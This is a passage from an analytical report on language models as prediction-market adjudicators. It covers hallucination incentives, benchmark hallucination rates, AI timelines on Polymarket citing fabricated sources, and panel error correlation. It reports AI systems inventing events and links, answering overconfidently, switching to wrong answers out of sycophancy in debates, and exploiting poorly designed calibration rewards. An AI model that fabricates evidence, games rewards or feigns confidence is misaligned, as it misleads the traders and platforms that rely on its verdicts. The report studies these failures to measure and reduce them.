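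By the earlier estimate, UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot got about 78 markets in 100 right, withheld a firm answer on 18 and got four wrong. Under the same rule, it scores 78 − (4 × 9) = 42. If UMA had forced it to answer the other 18 and it had got half of them right, its accuracy would have risen from 78% to 87%, but its score would have fallen to 87 − (13 × 9) = −30.

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and, formerly, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing so in the main benchmarks, not just in special tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the confidence threshold t. Stating the threshold makes one policy best at every value of t, namely answering only when confidence exceeds t. The 2026 version of their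 paper calls a penalty stated in the question an "open rubric".

That version also reports an experiment in which each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table shows scores without and with this check. The last column comes from runs in which the question stated how answers would be scored.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
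|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score that included a penalty, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a method that makes the model more reliable. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, most of all for Grok 4, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were overconfident even with the penalty stated.

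The check also improved accuracy slightly when the question stated that errors carried no penalty. Abstaining is pointless in that case, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This result supports giving a model a second try but is not evidence about abstention.

Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden scoring is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Their evidence shows that common tests reward guessing and that a different score would favor a different method, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to score well on those tests.

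### Tone and accuracy in post-training

Another cause is the way developers reward answers in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with it. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that people approve of, and their approval depends on tone as well as accuracy.

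Suppose raters compare a confident false answer with an honest "I'm not sure" and prefer the honest one only when they spot the error. If they spot it 40% of the time, they prefer the false answer the other 60%, and training on their preferences makes such answers more common. The same training improves accuracy where raters can easily check the facts. This may be why it has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note, but has not removed false details that few people would recognize.

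*Epistemic Traps* (2026) models this process mathematically. In the model, an assistant can give either a truthful answer, which may be less fluent or express doubt, or a false one that is fluent and confident. The assistant interprets its rewards as if fluency and truth were opposite ends of one scale, and can end up treating fluency as what earns the reward. The paper treats it as widely recognized that reward models often score polished, confident answers higher even when they are false. It doesn't measure how often this happens, so it explains how the problem could arise and persist but not how large it is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites related evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

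In 2023, OpenAI measured how reinforcement learning affected GPT-4's calibration, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the results. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much weaker after reinforcement learning. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attributes this loss of calibration to post-training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Developers can instead reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards of this kind and lose accuracy on harder questions.

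A reader can't treat a firm tone as evidence that a model is right, because tone partly reflects what raters liked, and raters often didn't know whether the answers they liked were true.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess when they can't answer a question correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a number, that only an expert would be likely to know. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

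Models take the test without web search, other tools or background documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong.

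| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra dates from its release in November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test. The other three figures date from late October.

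A model can answer most questions correctly and still give wrong answers to most of the rest, as Claude Fable 5.2 does. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists its accuracy as 79% and its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, as 67. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. About one in eight of the answers it gave were wrong.

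A model that can answer few questions can also have a low rate if it declines to answer the others. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%, and a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. The rate helps to predict whether an error will come with a warning, but it has to be read together with accuracy. It can also change with the effort setting, as it does for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

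Models have gained knowledge faster than they have learned to decline questions they can't answer. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The best accuracy is now twice as high, on a question set from which Artificial Analysis has removed the easiest items, but two of the four models in the table still guess on at least half of what they don't know. Hallucination rates also vary widely between developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. Pressure from right-or-wrong grading can't explain that spread, so a developer's training choices probably matter a lot.

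Other measures give very different numbers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that a few hours later this figure had changed to 2%, and the previous model's rate had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, conditions and formula used to produce it.

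Mainstream rankings have begun to give some credit for abstaining. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall score, so that accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Under these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and none wrong benefits from guessing only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the model gets 79% right and none wrong, the threshold rises to about 70%, because each error is then a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although models aren't told the exact penalty and other parts of the index, such as HLE-Diamond, still give no credit for "I don't know".

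### When the evidence is false

A model that settles markets usually has web search, which AA-Omniscience excludes. Search reduces hallucination, and a model needs it for events after its training ended. But the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing conclusive. Searching well also takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misinterprets an acronym in the question will search for the wrong thing. A model with search can also be wrong because it relies on a false page.

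Polymarket's own website provides a large example. Its busiest markets carry a "Market Context" timeline of AI-generated entries that describe news events and explain how they moved the price. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded every timeline on markets with at least $1 million at stake, covering 152 markets and more than 65,000 entries. CJR published the results on 27 August 2026 in *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*.

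One entry in the market on the 2028 presidential election stated that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a run for president. She had not, and the Associated Press link it cited led to a page that doesn't exist. Six weeks later, another entry reported that a fundraising shortfall had cut her market price by 40%, citing a dead AP link that misspelled her name. Other entries stated that Pete Buttigieg had withdrawn from the race in March 2026, and that Josh Shapiro had lost his reelection bid in July 2025 and then won it that September.

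The researchers sent the AP a list of 353 web addresses that the timelines had attributed to it. A spokesperson confirmed that none belonged to a real AP story, since they all lacked the item number that AP addresses contain. Almost a third of the markets with timeline entries had at least one false AP link, and the errors were concentrated in election markets.

Some links led to real pages but were labeled with the wrong source. One labeled CNN led to a community news site in Madison, Wisconsin, one labeled The Hill led to a communications firm, and one labeled Reuters led to a local sports radio station.

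The most serious case concerned a market on when the United States and Iran would reach an agreement. On 23 May a timeline entry said that the Financial Times had reported a deal, but the link went to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network known as Portal Kombat. The Financial Times article said that the two countries were "edging closer" to an agreement, and President Trump put the odds at 50/50. Pravda Trump had misreported this as a finished deal. The Tow Center found more than a thousand citations of the network across Polymarket, including dozens that the timelines attributed to outlets such as Reuters and the Wall Street Journal.

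The study doesn't give an overall error rate. The 353 false AP addresses amount to about one for every 184 entries, but the researchers didn't check every claim in every entry, so the true error rate could be much higher. They also couldn't tell which system made the errors. The search results come from Linkup, a company that sells web search to AI developers, but Polymarket might display Linkup's output directly or use it to write the summaries. Neither company answered the researchers' questions.

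Polymarket labels the timelines as experimental and AI-generated and states that the summary "plays no role in how this market resolves", so the study doesn't show that false entries have settled any bets. It does show two kinds of failure that a model with web search can produce when it rules on a market. The Ocasio-Cortez entries appear to be invented. The timeline gives a reason for each price movement, and a system that has to supply a reason may make one up when it finds none, much as a model does on a test that gives no credit for abstaining. A program that opened each link would have caught these entries.

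It would not have caught the Iran entry, because the link worked and the page did report a deal. UMA's link filter would also have let it through. To reject it, a model would have had to notice that the page didn't belong to the Financial Times, or find the original article and see that it said something else. A model that trusted the page could have ruled that the two countries had reached an agreement, even if it had a low hallucination rate on a test without web search.

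## How often model verdicts are wrong, alone and in panels

Researchers measure a model's accuracy as an adjudicator by giving it questions from markets that have already closed. The model reads evidence from the web and returns a verdict, which the researchers compare with the recorded outcome. In the main tests, verdicts differed from outcomes on 5% to 29% of questions. Using a panel of several models has helped very little, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

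### GPT-4o on busy markets

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a 2025 test on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume. The system used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o first rewrote each question to make its dates explicit. A search service then found sources, and the system downloaded whole pages instead of relying on excerpts. GPT-4o read the pages, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

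The verdict matched Polymarket's outcome 89.3% of the time, so about 178 verdicts were wrong. Accuracy was 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. The system did best on events with a clear end and an official result. It did worse on questions that required it to put events in order or count them over a period, such as how often Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin in March. News stories rarely contain the counts and sequences that such questions need. GPT-4o also tended to confuse pages from before the event with pages from after it. Spelling out the dates helped, though Chainlink doesn't report by how much.

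The test probably overstates GPT-4o's accuracy, partly because busy markets get more news coverage than small ones. Tarun Kota of Yale points out in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that Chainlink did not exclude events the model might remember from its training. Chainlink also mentions no date limit on the search, so GPT-4o may have read reports of how the market resolved. Because Chainlink gives no measure of confidence, readers can't tell how many of the 178 wrong answers GPT-4o gave with low confidence.

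### Five models on disputed markets

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had resolved by late October 2025. Each model ruled on each market three times under that market's rules, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same verdict in all three runs | Repeated verdicts that differed from UMA's |
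|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.6%) | 227 | 0 or more |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.2%) | 249 | at least 18 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 (88.0%) | 248 | at least 20 |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.4%) | 166 | 0 or more |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71.4%) | 223 | at least 38 |

The last column follows from the other two. Claude 4.5 Sonnet disagreed with UMA on 31 markets but changed its answer between runs on only 11. Even if all 11 were among the 31, it gave the same verdict in all three runs on at least 20 markets where UMA ruled differently. Anyone who treated repetition as a sign of reliability would have accepted those verdicts.

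*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same weakness on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The study put each question to a model 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached that level of agreement more often than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate. The 48% figure doesn't apply to most markets, which are far easier than GPQA, but the result shows that a model can repeat the same error many times.

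Wen and colleagues measured agreement with UMA, which is different from accuracy. In the Ukraine minerals market, UMA settled on YES although there was no deal, so a model that correctly answered NO would have counted as wrong. Liu and colleagues note that a final token vote defines the correct outcome, leaving no independent check. Some of Claude's 20 repeated disagreements with UMA may therefore be UMA's mistakes. Others may come from markets such as the one on Zelensky's suit, where reasonable people disagreed about the rules.

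Two features of the design could have raised the scores. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but that instruction doesn't stop a search engine from returning later reports of the vote. They also don't say how many of the 259 markets ended in NO. If most did, a program that always answered NO might have done about as well as the weakest model.

Not all disputed markets are hard to decide. Many are disputed only because someone proposed an outcome too early, and the event may be over by the time UMA votes.

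A platform could send only the contentious markets to people if it could identify them in advance. Wen and colleagues tested this too, giving models only the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which someone later disputed. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o 40%. The statistical method in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) did better, giving a random disputed market a higher risk score than a random undisputed one 78% of the time. But only 0.31% of the markets in that study were disputed, so most of its flags would still be false alarms.

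### Three models with the same evidence

Kota's own experiment is the most detailed test of models as adjudicators. It uses 1,189 questions from KalshiBench, a public set of resolved Kalshi markets. All of them closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were unlikely to know the outcomes from training. For each question, the search engine Exa returned up to ten sources, dated no later than one day after the market resolved. Three models received the same sources, and each had to answer YES or NO, state its confidence and give its reasons. The models could not abstain, and the prompt told them to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous.

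The thesis text names the models as GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, but its tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 Nano. Kota doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear which OpenAI model produced the results.

| Method | Correct verdicts out of 1,189 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 979 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 980 | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 966 | 81.2% |
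| Majority vote of the three | 986 | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 992 | 83.4% |
| Debate, then a vote | 905 | 76.1% |

A program that always answered NO would have scored 59%. The weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek-V3 did alone, using roughly three times as many model calls. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the tests in the thesis only compare voting with debate. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, 486 of which supply two questions each, so the effective sample is smaller. With one question per market, voting was 81.9% accurate and debate 75.5%.

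The weighted vote was right on 93% of questions about sports, 91% about elections and 79% about politics, but only 66% about cryptocurrency and 58% about companies. Kota attributes much of the trouble with cryptocurrency to the search engine, which returns commentary and forecasts when the question needs a price at an exact time. A price service would supply that directly, as UMA's Code Runner does. On elections, the best single model was 95% accurate, but the vote sometimes overruled it when it was right.

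Kota counts Kalshi's rulings as the truth, but these can be debatable too. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a particular Claude model would be the "top-ranked AI model" on 30 April 2026. The rule didn't specify which ranking to use. Rankings can disagree on the same day, so the outcome depended on which one Kalshi chose. A model that relied on a ranking with a different result would have been marked wrong for a defensible answer.

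### Five kinds of failure

Kota read through the wrong verdicts and sorted the causes into five types.

A retrieval failure happens when the sources lack the decisive fact. One market was on whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in season 51 of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the ten sources listed other hosts and never mentioned him. All three models answered NO, citing his absence from several credible lists.

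In a temporal reasoning error, the model misjudges how the dates of its sources relate to the event. One market was on whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026. It did, but the sources were all forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models reasoned correctly that a forecast doesn't prove the index passed that level. They then treated the lack of proof as evidence that it hadn't, and all three answered NO.

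Kota counts invented readings of the rules, as well as invented facts, as hallucination. A market on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl* asked whether "Star" would appear on it, and the rules made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. The correct answer was YES. One model treated "Star" as a performer, found no such person on the album and answered NO with a confidence of 0.75. The other two models' output said the word did not appear in the lyrics, although the sources included several articles about the lyrics. Those two models may never have been given the full lyrics.

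Shared bias means that all the models have the relevant evidence and misjudge it in the same way. For example, one market was on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the House bill would cut about $625 billion and the Senate bill over $200 billion more. All three models recognized that this passed the threshold but still answered NO, because no source stated that a bill had become law.

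Persuasive error propagation can happen only in a debate, when one model's argument for a wrong answer leads another model to abandon the right one. For this error, Kota reports only how often the models changed their answers and gives no example question.

The types overlap. Better search results would have prevented the S&P 500 error and probably the Medicaid one, so both could count as retrieval failures. Kota doesn't report how many errors belong to each type, so we can't tell from the examples which type matters most. In each example, every model answered NO when the truth was YES, because the sources didn't confirm that something had happened. Kota blames this partly on the forced choice between YES and NO, which gave the models no way to report that the evidence was missing.

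Language models make the same kind of mistake when they read financial filings. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search 15,600 company reports for limits that lenders had set on a borrower's finances, such as a maximum level of debt. All four read the same passages, which a program had selected by keyword. Other models read a sample of the reports in full. When the four agreed that a report contained a limit, they were right in 138 of 140 cases. When they agreed that it contained none, about one report in twenty did contain one.

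Gun traced 16 of these omissions and found that all came from rules the models shared, such as which passages they received and which kinds of clause the prompt named. In none of them had four models overlooked a clause they had read and been asked to record. An adjudicator that relies on a few search results has the same weakness, so a unanimous NO probably deserves more suspicion than a unanimous YES.

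### What the debate changed

In the debating system, each model first ruled on its own. It then read the other two models' verdicts and reasoning, without the models' names, and could change its verdict before a final vote. The prompt told it to do so only if it found a specific error in its own analysis or found evidence it had overlooked.

The result was 81 fewer correct verdicts than a simple majority vote produced. Kota attributes this to persuasive errors and to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with others. But the models revised only 88 of their 3,567 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if every change from right to wrong had lost the panel a correct verdict, and no change from wrong to right had gained it one, the revisions would explain only 45 of the 81.

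The debating system was behind before the debate began. Undoing the revisions puts the OpenAI model's accuracy in the opening round at about 75%, compared with 82% when it worked alone. The other two models were at about 76%. Kota describes the opening round as identical to the voting system, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The debate prompt includes the instruction to rule "based only on the evidence provided" and requires detailed step-by-step reasoning. That difference, or some other change between the two runs, probably accounts for most of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that this debate didn't improve the verdicts, but not that debate makes them much worse.

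Debate has worked on other tasks. Kota cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which accuracy rose from about 70% to 95% when three models debated arithmetic problems. In arithmetic, a model can check each step of another's argument, so a correct answer tends to win. It is harder to check whether missing evidence means that an event didn't happen, and a wrong argument can look as good as a right one. On the 187 questions where the models disagreed at first, the panel was right only 54% of the time after debating.

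Debate seemed to affect some models more than others. The OpenAI model, whose errors were the least like those of the other two, dropped 26 right answers and corrected 16 wrong ones. DeepSeek dropped three and corrected nine. A panel gains most from a member whose errors differ from the others', but debate hurt that member the most here. The counts are small, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

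### Why a panel adds so little

If three models are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.82 this comes to 91.4%. Kota's panel managed 82.9%, barely more than a single model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains the shortfall. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two models and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, as they can when the error rates are equal. Then

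chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In Kota's test, DeepSeek was wrong on 17.6% of questions and Llama on 18.8%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.689. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3.3% of questions. The correlation adds 10.2 percentage points, for a total of 13.5%, which means Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. The other two pairs of models had error correlations of 0.580 and 0.529.

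All three models were wrong together on 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent. No voting rule can get those 114 right, because none of the models gave the right answer. Chen (2026) states the general limit in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If all members of a panel are wrong together on a share β of questions, no system that picks one of their answers can be more than 1 − β accurate. For Kota's panel the limit is 90.4%, which is lower than the accuracy a simple majority vote would have reached with independent errors.

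Larger panels have the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The study estimates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth, where r is the average correlation between their errors:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The correlation r for Kohli's nine models was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, Kota's three models are equivalent to about 1.4. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, which is 2.6 votes for Kohli's panel. That panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were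 right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right on nearly every such question.

A legal test had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority vote was often still wrong. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A platform that can tell which model is best may therefore get more accurate verdicts by using that model alone.

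Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues examined 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy matters as well as the correlation, so choosing a less similar model that makes more mistakes may not improve the pair. However, Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when the quality was about the same.

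Part of the correlation in Kota's test comes from its design, because all three models read the same sources. If an important article was missing, none of them saw it. Panel members that search separately might share fewer errors, though those using similar search engines would still find many of the same pages.

### Agreement and confidence as warnings

A panel can be useful even if it is no more accurate than one model, because disagreement among its members can show which verdicts to check. In Kota's test, the three models agreed on 978 questions and were right on 88.3% of them. They split two to one on the other 211, where the majority was right only 57.8% of the time, little better than chance.

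Confidence adds information when the models agree. Kota averaged the three stated confidences for each question and divided the questions at the median, 0.91.

| | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous, low confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, low confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

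The majority vote was wrong 203 times, and the panel was unanimous in 114 of those cases. A platform that escalated only split votes would therefore miss more than half of the errors. It would settle 82% of questions automatically, and 9.6% of all verdicts in the test would be unflagged errors.

Kota suggests settling only the 563 questions where the models agreed with high confidence. Coverage, the share of questions settled without escalation, then falls to 47%, and 12 unflagged errors remain. If people ruled correctly on the other 626, only 1% of all verdicts would be wrong, but they would have to examine 435 correct verdicts to find the 191 wrong ones. When the models split, accuracy was about the same whether confidence was high or low.

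The 97.87% figure is based on 12 errors in 563 questions, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.7%, and the range is wider if questions from the same market tend to go wrong together. Kota also chose the cut-off using the same questions that measured its performance, so the cut-off needs to be tested on new questions before anyone relies on it. On a platform with many questions about companies and few about sports, fewer verdicts would probably be unanimous and confident, and more of those would be wrong.

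Gorbett and colleagues suggest another way to expose shared errors, which needs no answer key. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is below 72 and whether it is above 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. In the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both had accepted. It misses errors when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. For example, the three models that ruled on the S&P 500 might well have passed the check by rejecting the claim that the index had crossed the line and accepting the claim that it had stayed below it.

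### Tests with newer models

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They work at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters and needs many resolved questions to evaluate them. In autumn 2025 their system wrote 1,499 questions about events due by the end of the year, on subjects such as regulation, diplomacy and court cases. In January 2026 three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each question. If they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 made a tie-breaking ruling.

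A professional forecaster then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. One YES should have been NO and one NO should have been YES. The other two questions should have been annulled because the sources named in their rules had not published the data. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

This is much lower than the 17% in Kota's test, but better models are only one possible reason. The FutureSearch agents could search again if their first results were poor, whereas Kota's models had to work with whatever Exa returned. The questions were also cleaner, because the system had discarded about nine in ten of its drafts. It removed duplicates and kept only questions that other agents rated as unambiguous and certain to be resolvable. Real markets aren't filtered this way, and people with money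 at stake sometimes plant false evidence about them.

The agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, or about 9%. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while the agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. Changing the prompt may therefore be an easy way to get more varied verdicts from one model. The paper doesn't report whether the four errors came from unanimous verdicts, so it is unclear how many a rule based on disagreement would have caught.

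Gemini 3 Pro also tended not to rule that a question had no valid answer. Its agents alone would have annulled none, and all five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5. Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini tended to accept snippets from Google's search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. If a market's rules specify which sources count, this could produce a verdict that is factually true but wrong under the resolution criteria.

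No published test appears to have measured the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on settling markets. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B are a poor guide to how these newer models would do. A current model would probably not mistake "Star" for a performer, and it could run a new search if it noticed that all its sources were old forecasts. The older results are more informative about errors that start outside the model. When the sources leave out Glen Powell, no model can use them to establish that he hosted a show, although a better one might report that it couldn't tell. A model also can't determine which ranking Kalshi will choose when the rule doesn't name one.

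There is also little reason to expect newer models to make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. On a YES or NO market, two wrong models always agree because there is only one wrong answer. More accurate models in the study tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

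In June 2026, Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On one set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 were marked wrong on 17 (5.2%). Some of these may be faults in the answer key or the grading, which would look the same as model errors in the results. If all 17 are real errors, a panel of all 67 models would have had no correct answer to choose from on about one problem in twenty.

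Measuring how often models are wrong takes more work as they improve. The forecaster who checked FutureSearch's results spent an average of 13 minutes on each question. At that pace, estimating an error rate near 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 330 hours, because it would require checking about 1,500 questions.

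## What an unflagged wrong verdict costs

A model that is wrong 5% of the time may be accurate enough to settle a small market on a football match but not a large one on a peace deal. The accuracy a platform should require before paying out on a model's verdict without a review depends on what a wrong payout costs, what a review costs and how often reviewers are wrong.

### The price of each kind of verdict

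A verdict can be right or wrong, and the model can give it firmly or mark it as doubtful. Suppose a platform pays out at once on firm verdicts and sends doubtful ones to people. Let L be the loss from a wrong payout, c the cost of the delay and the review, and h the reviewers' error rate. The four kinds of verdict then have these average costs:

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
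| Firm verdict, paid at once | 0 | L |
| Doubtful verdict, sent to people | c + hL | c + hL |

The two entries in the bottom row are equal because people decide the question afresh, and the model assumes that they err equally often whatever the first verdict was. If the model is right with probability p, paying at once costs (1 − p)L on average. The platform should therefore settle without a review only if (1 − p)L is less than c + hL. Dividing by L and rearranging gives

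p > 1 − h − c/L

In a market where a wrong payout costs $1,000,000, a review costs $5,000 and reviewers are wrong 1% of the time, sending the question to reviewers costs $15,000 on average. That is $5,000 for the review plus $10,000 for the 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. The model should therefore settle the market itself only if it is more than 98.5% likely to be right. If a wrong payout costs $10,000 and a review $500, the average cost of using reviewers falls to $600 and the threshold to 94%. Under the scoring rule that deducts points for wrong answers, those thresholds correspond to penalties of about 66 and 16 points.

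Suppose the model reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. The platform calculates from the reported figure that settling the $1,000,000 market without a review will cost $10,000 on average. That is less than the $15,000 cost of a review, so the platform pays out without one. The true average cost is $100,000, which is $85,000 more than the review would have cost.

A model can also be too doubtful. If it is right 99% of the time but reports 90%, the platform pays for a review it didn't need. In both cases the extra cost is L times the distance between the model's true accuracy and the threshold:

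| Reported confidence | True accuracy | Extra cost, $1,000,000 market | Extra cost, $10,000 market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | $85,000 | $400 |
| 90% | 99% | $5,000 | $500 |

Unflagged errors cost 17 times as much as needless reviews in the large market, but slightly less in the small one. A single unflagged error in the small market still costs far more than a single needless review ($10,000 against $600), but with a model that is right 99% of the time, the platform would pay for 99 needless reviews to catch one error.

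The three-model panel ruled on 1,189 Kalshi questions and was wrong 203 times. A platform that settled only the panel's unanimous, confident verdicts would have let 12 errors through and sent 626 questions to human reviewers. The table gives the total cost of three policies, assuming reviewers are wrong 1% of the time.

| Loss from a wrong payout | Cost of a review | Settle everything | Review everything | Review only the doubtful |
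|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $203 million | $17.8 million | $21.4 million |
| $10,000 | $500 | $2.03 million | $713,000 | $496,000 |
| $1,000 | $500 | $203,000 | $606,000 | $331,000 |

For the middle row, using the panel's warnings costs about 30% less than reviewing everything. At $1,000,000 a market, even the panel's most confident verdicts fall short of the 98.5% threshold. They were right 97.9% of the time, though 563 questions are too few to be sure of a gap this small. At $1,000 a market, the platform should accept the errors and pay out.

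All of this depends on how accurate the reviewers are. They are most likely to get the hard questions, and they may do worse on those than on average. If they are wrong 10% of the time, reviewing a question in the $1,000,000 market costs $105,000 on average, and a model that is right 90% of the time should settle it after all. Nobody has a good measure of h for UMA's voters, because their vote defines the outcome.

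### Money that only changes hands

One objection is that L is much smaller than the sum at stake. In a prediction market, every dollar one trader wrongly loses goes to another, so traders as a group are no poorer. On this view, L should include only losses that nobody gains from, such as lawsuits, wasted effort and lost business.

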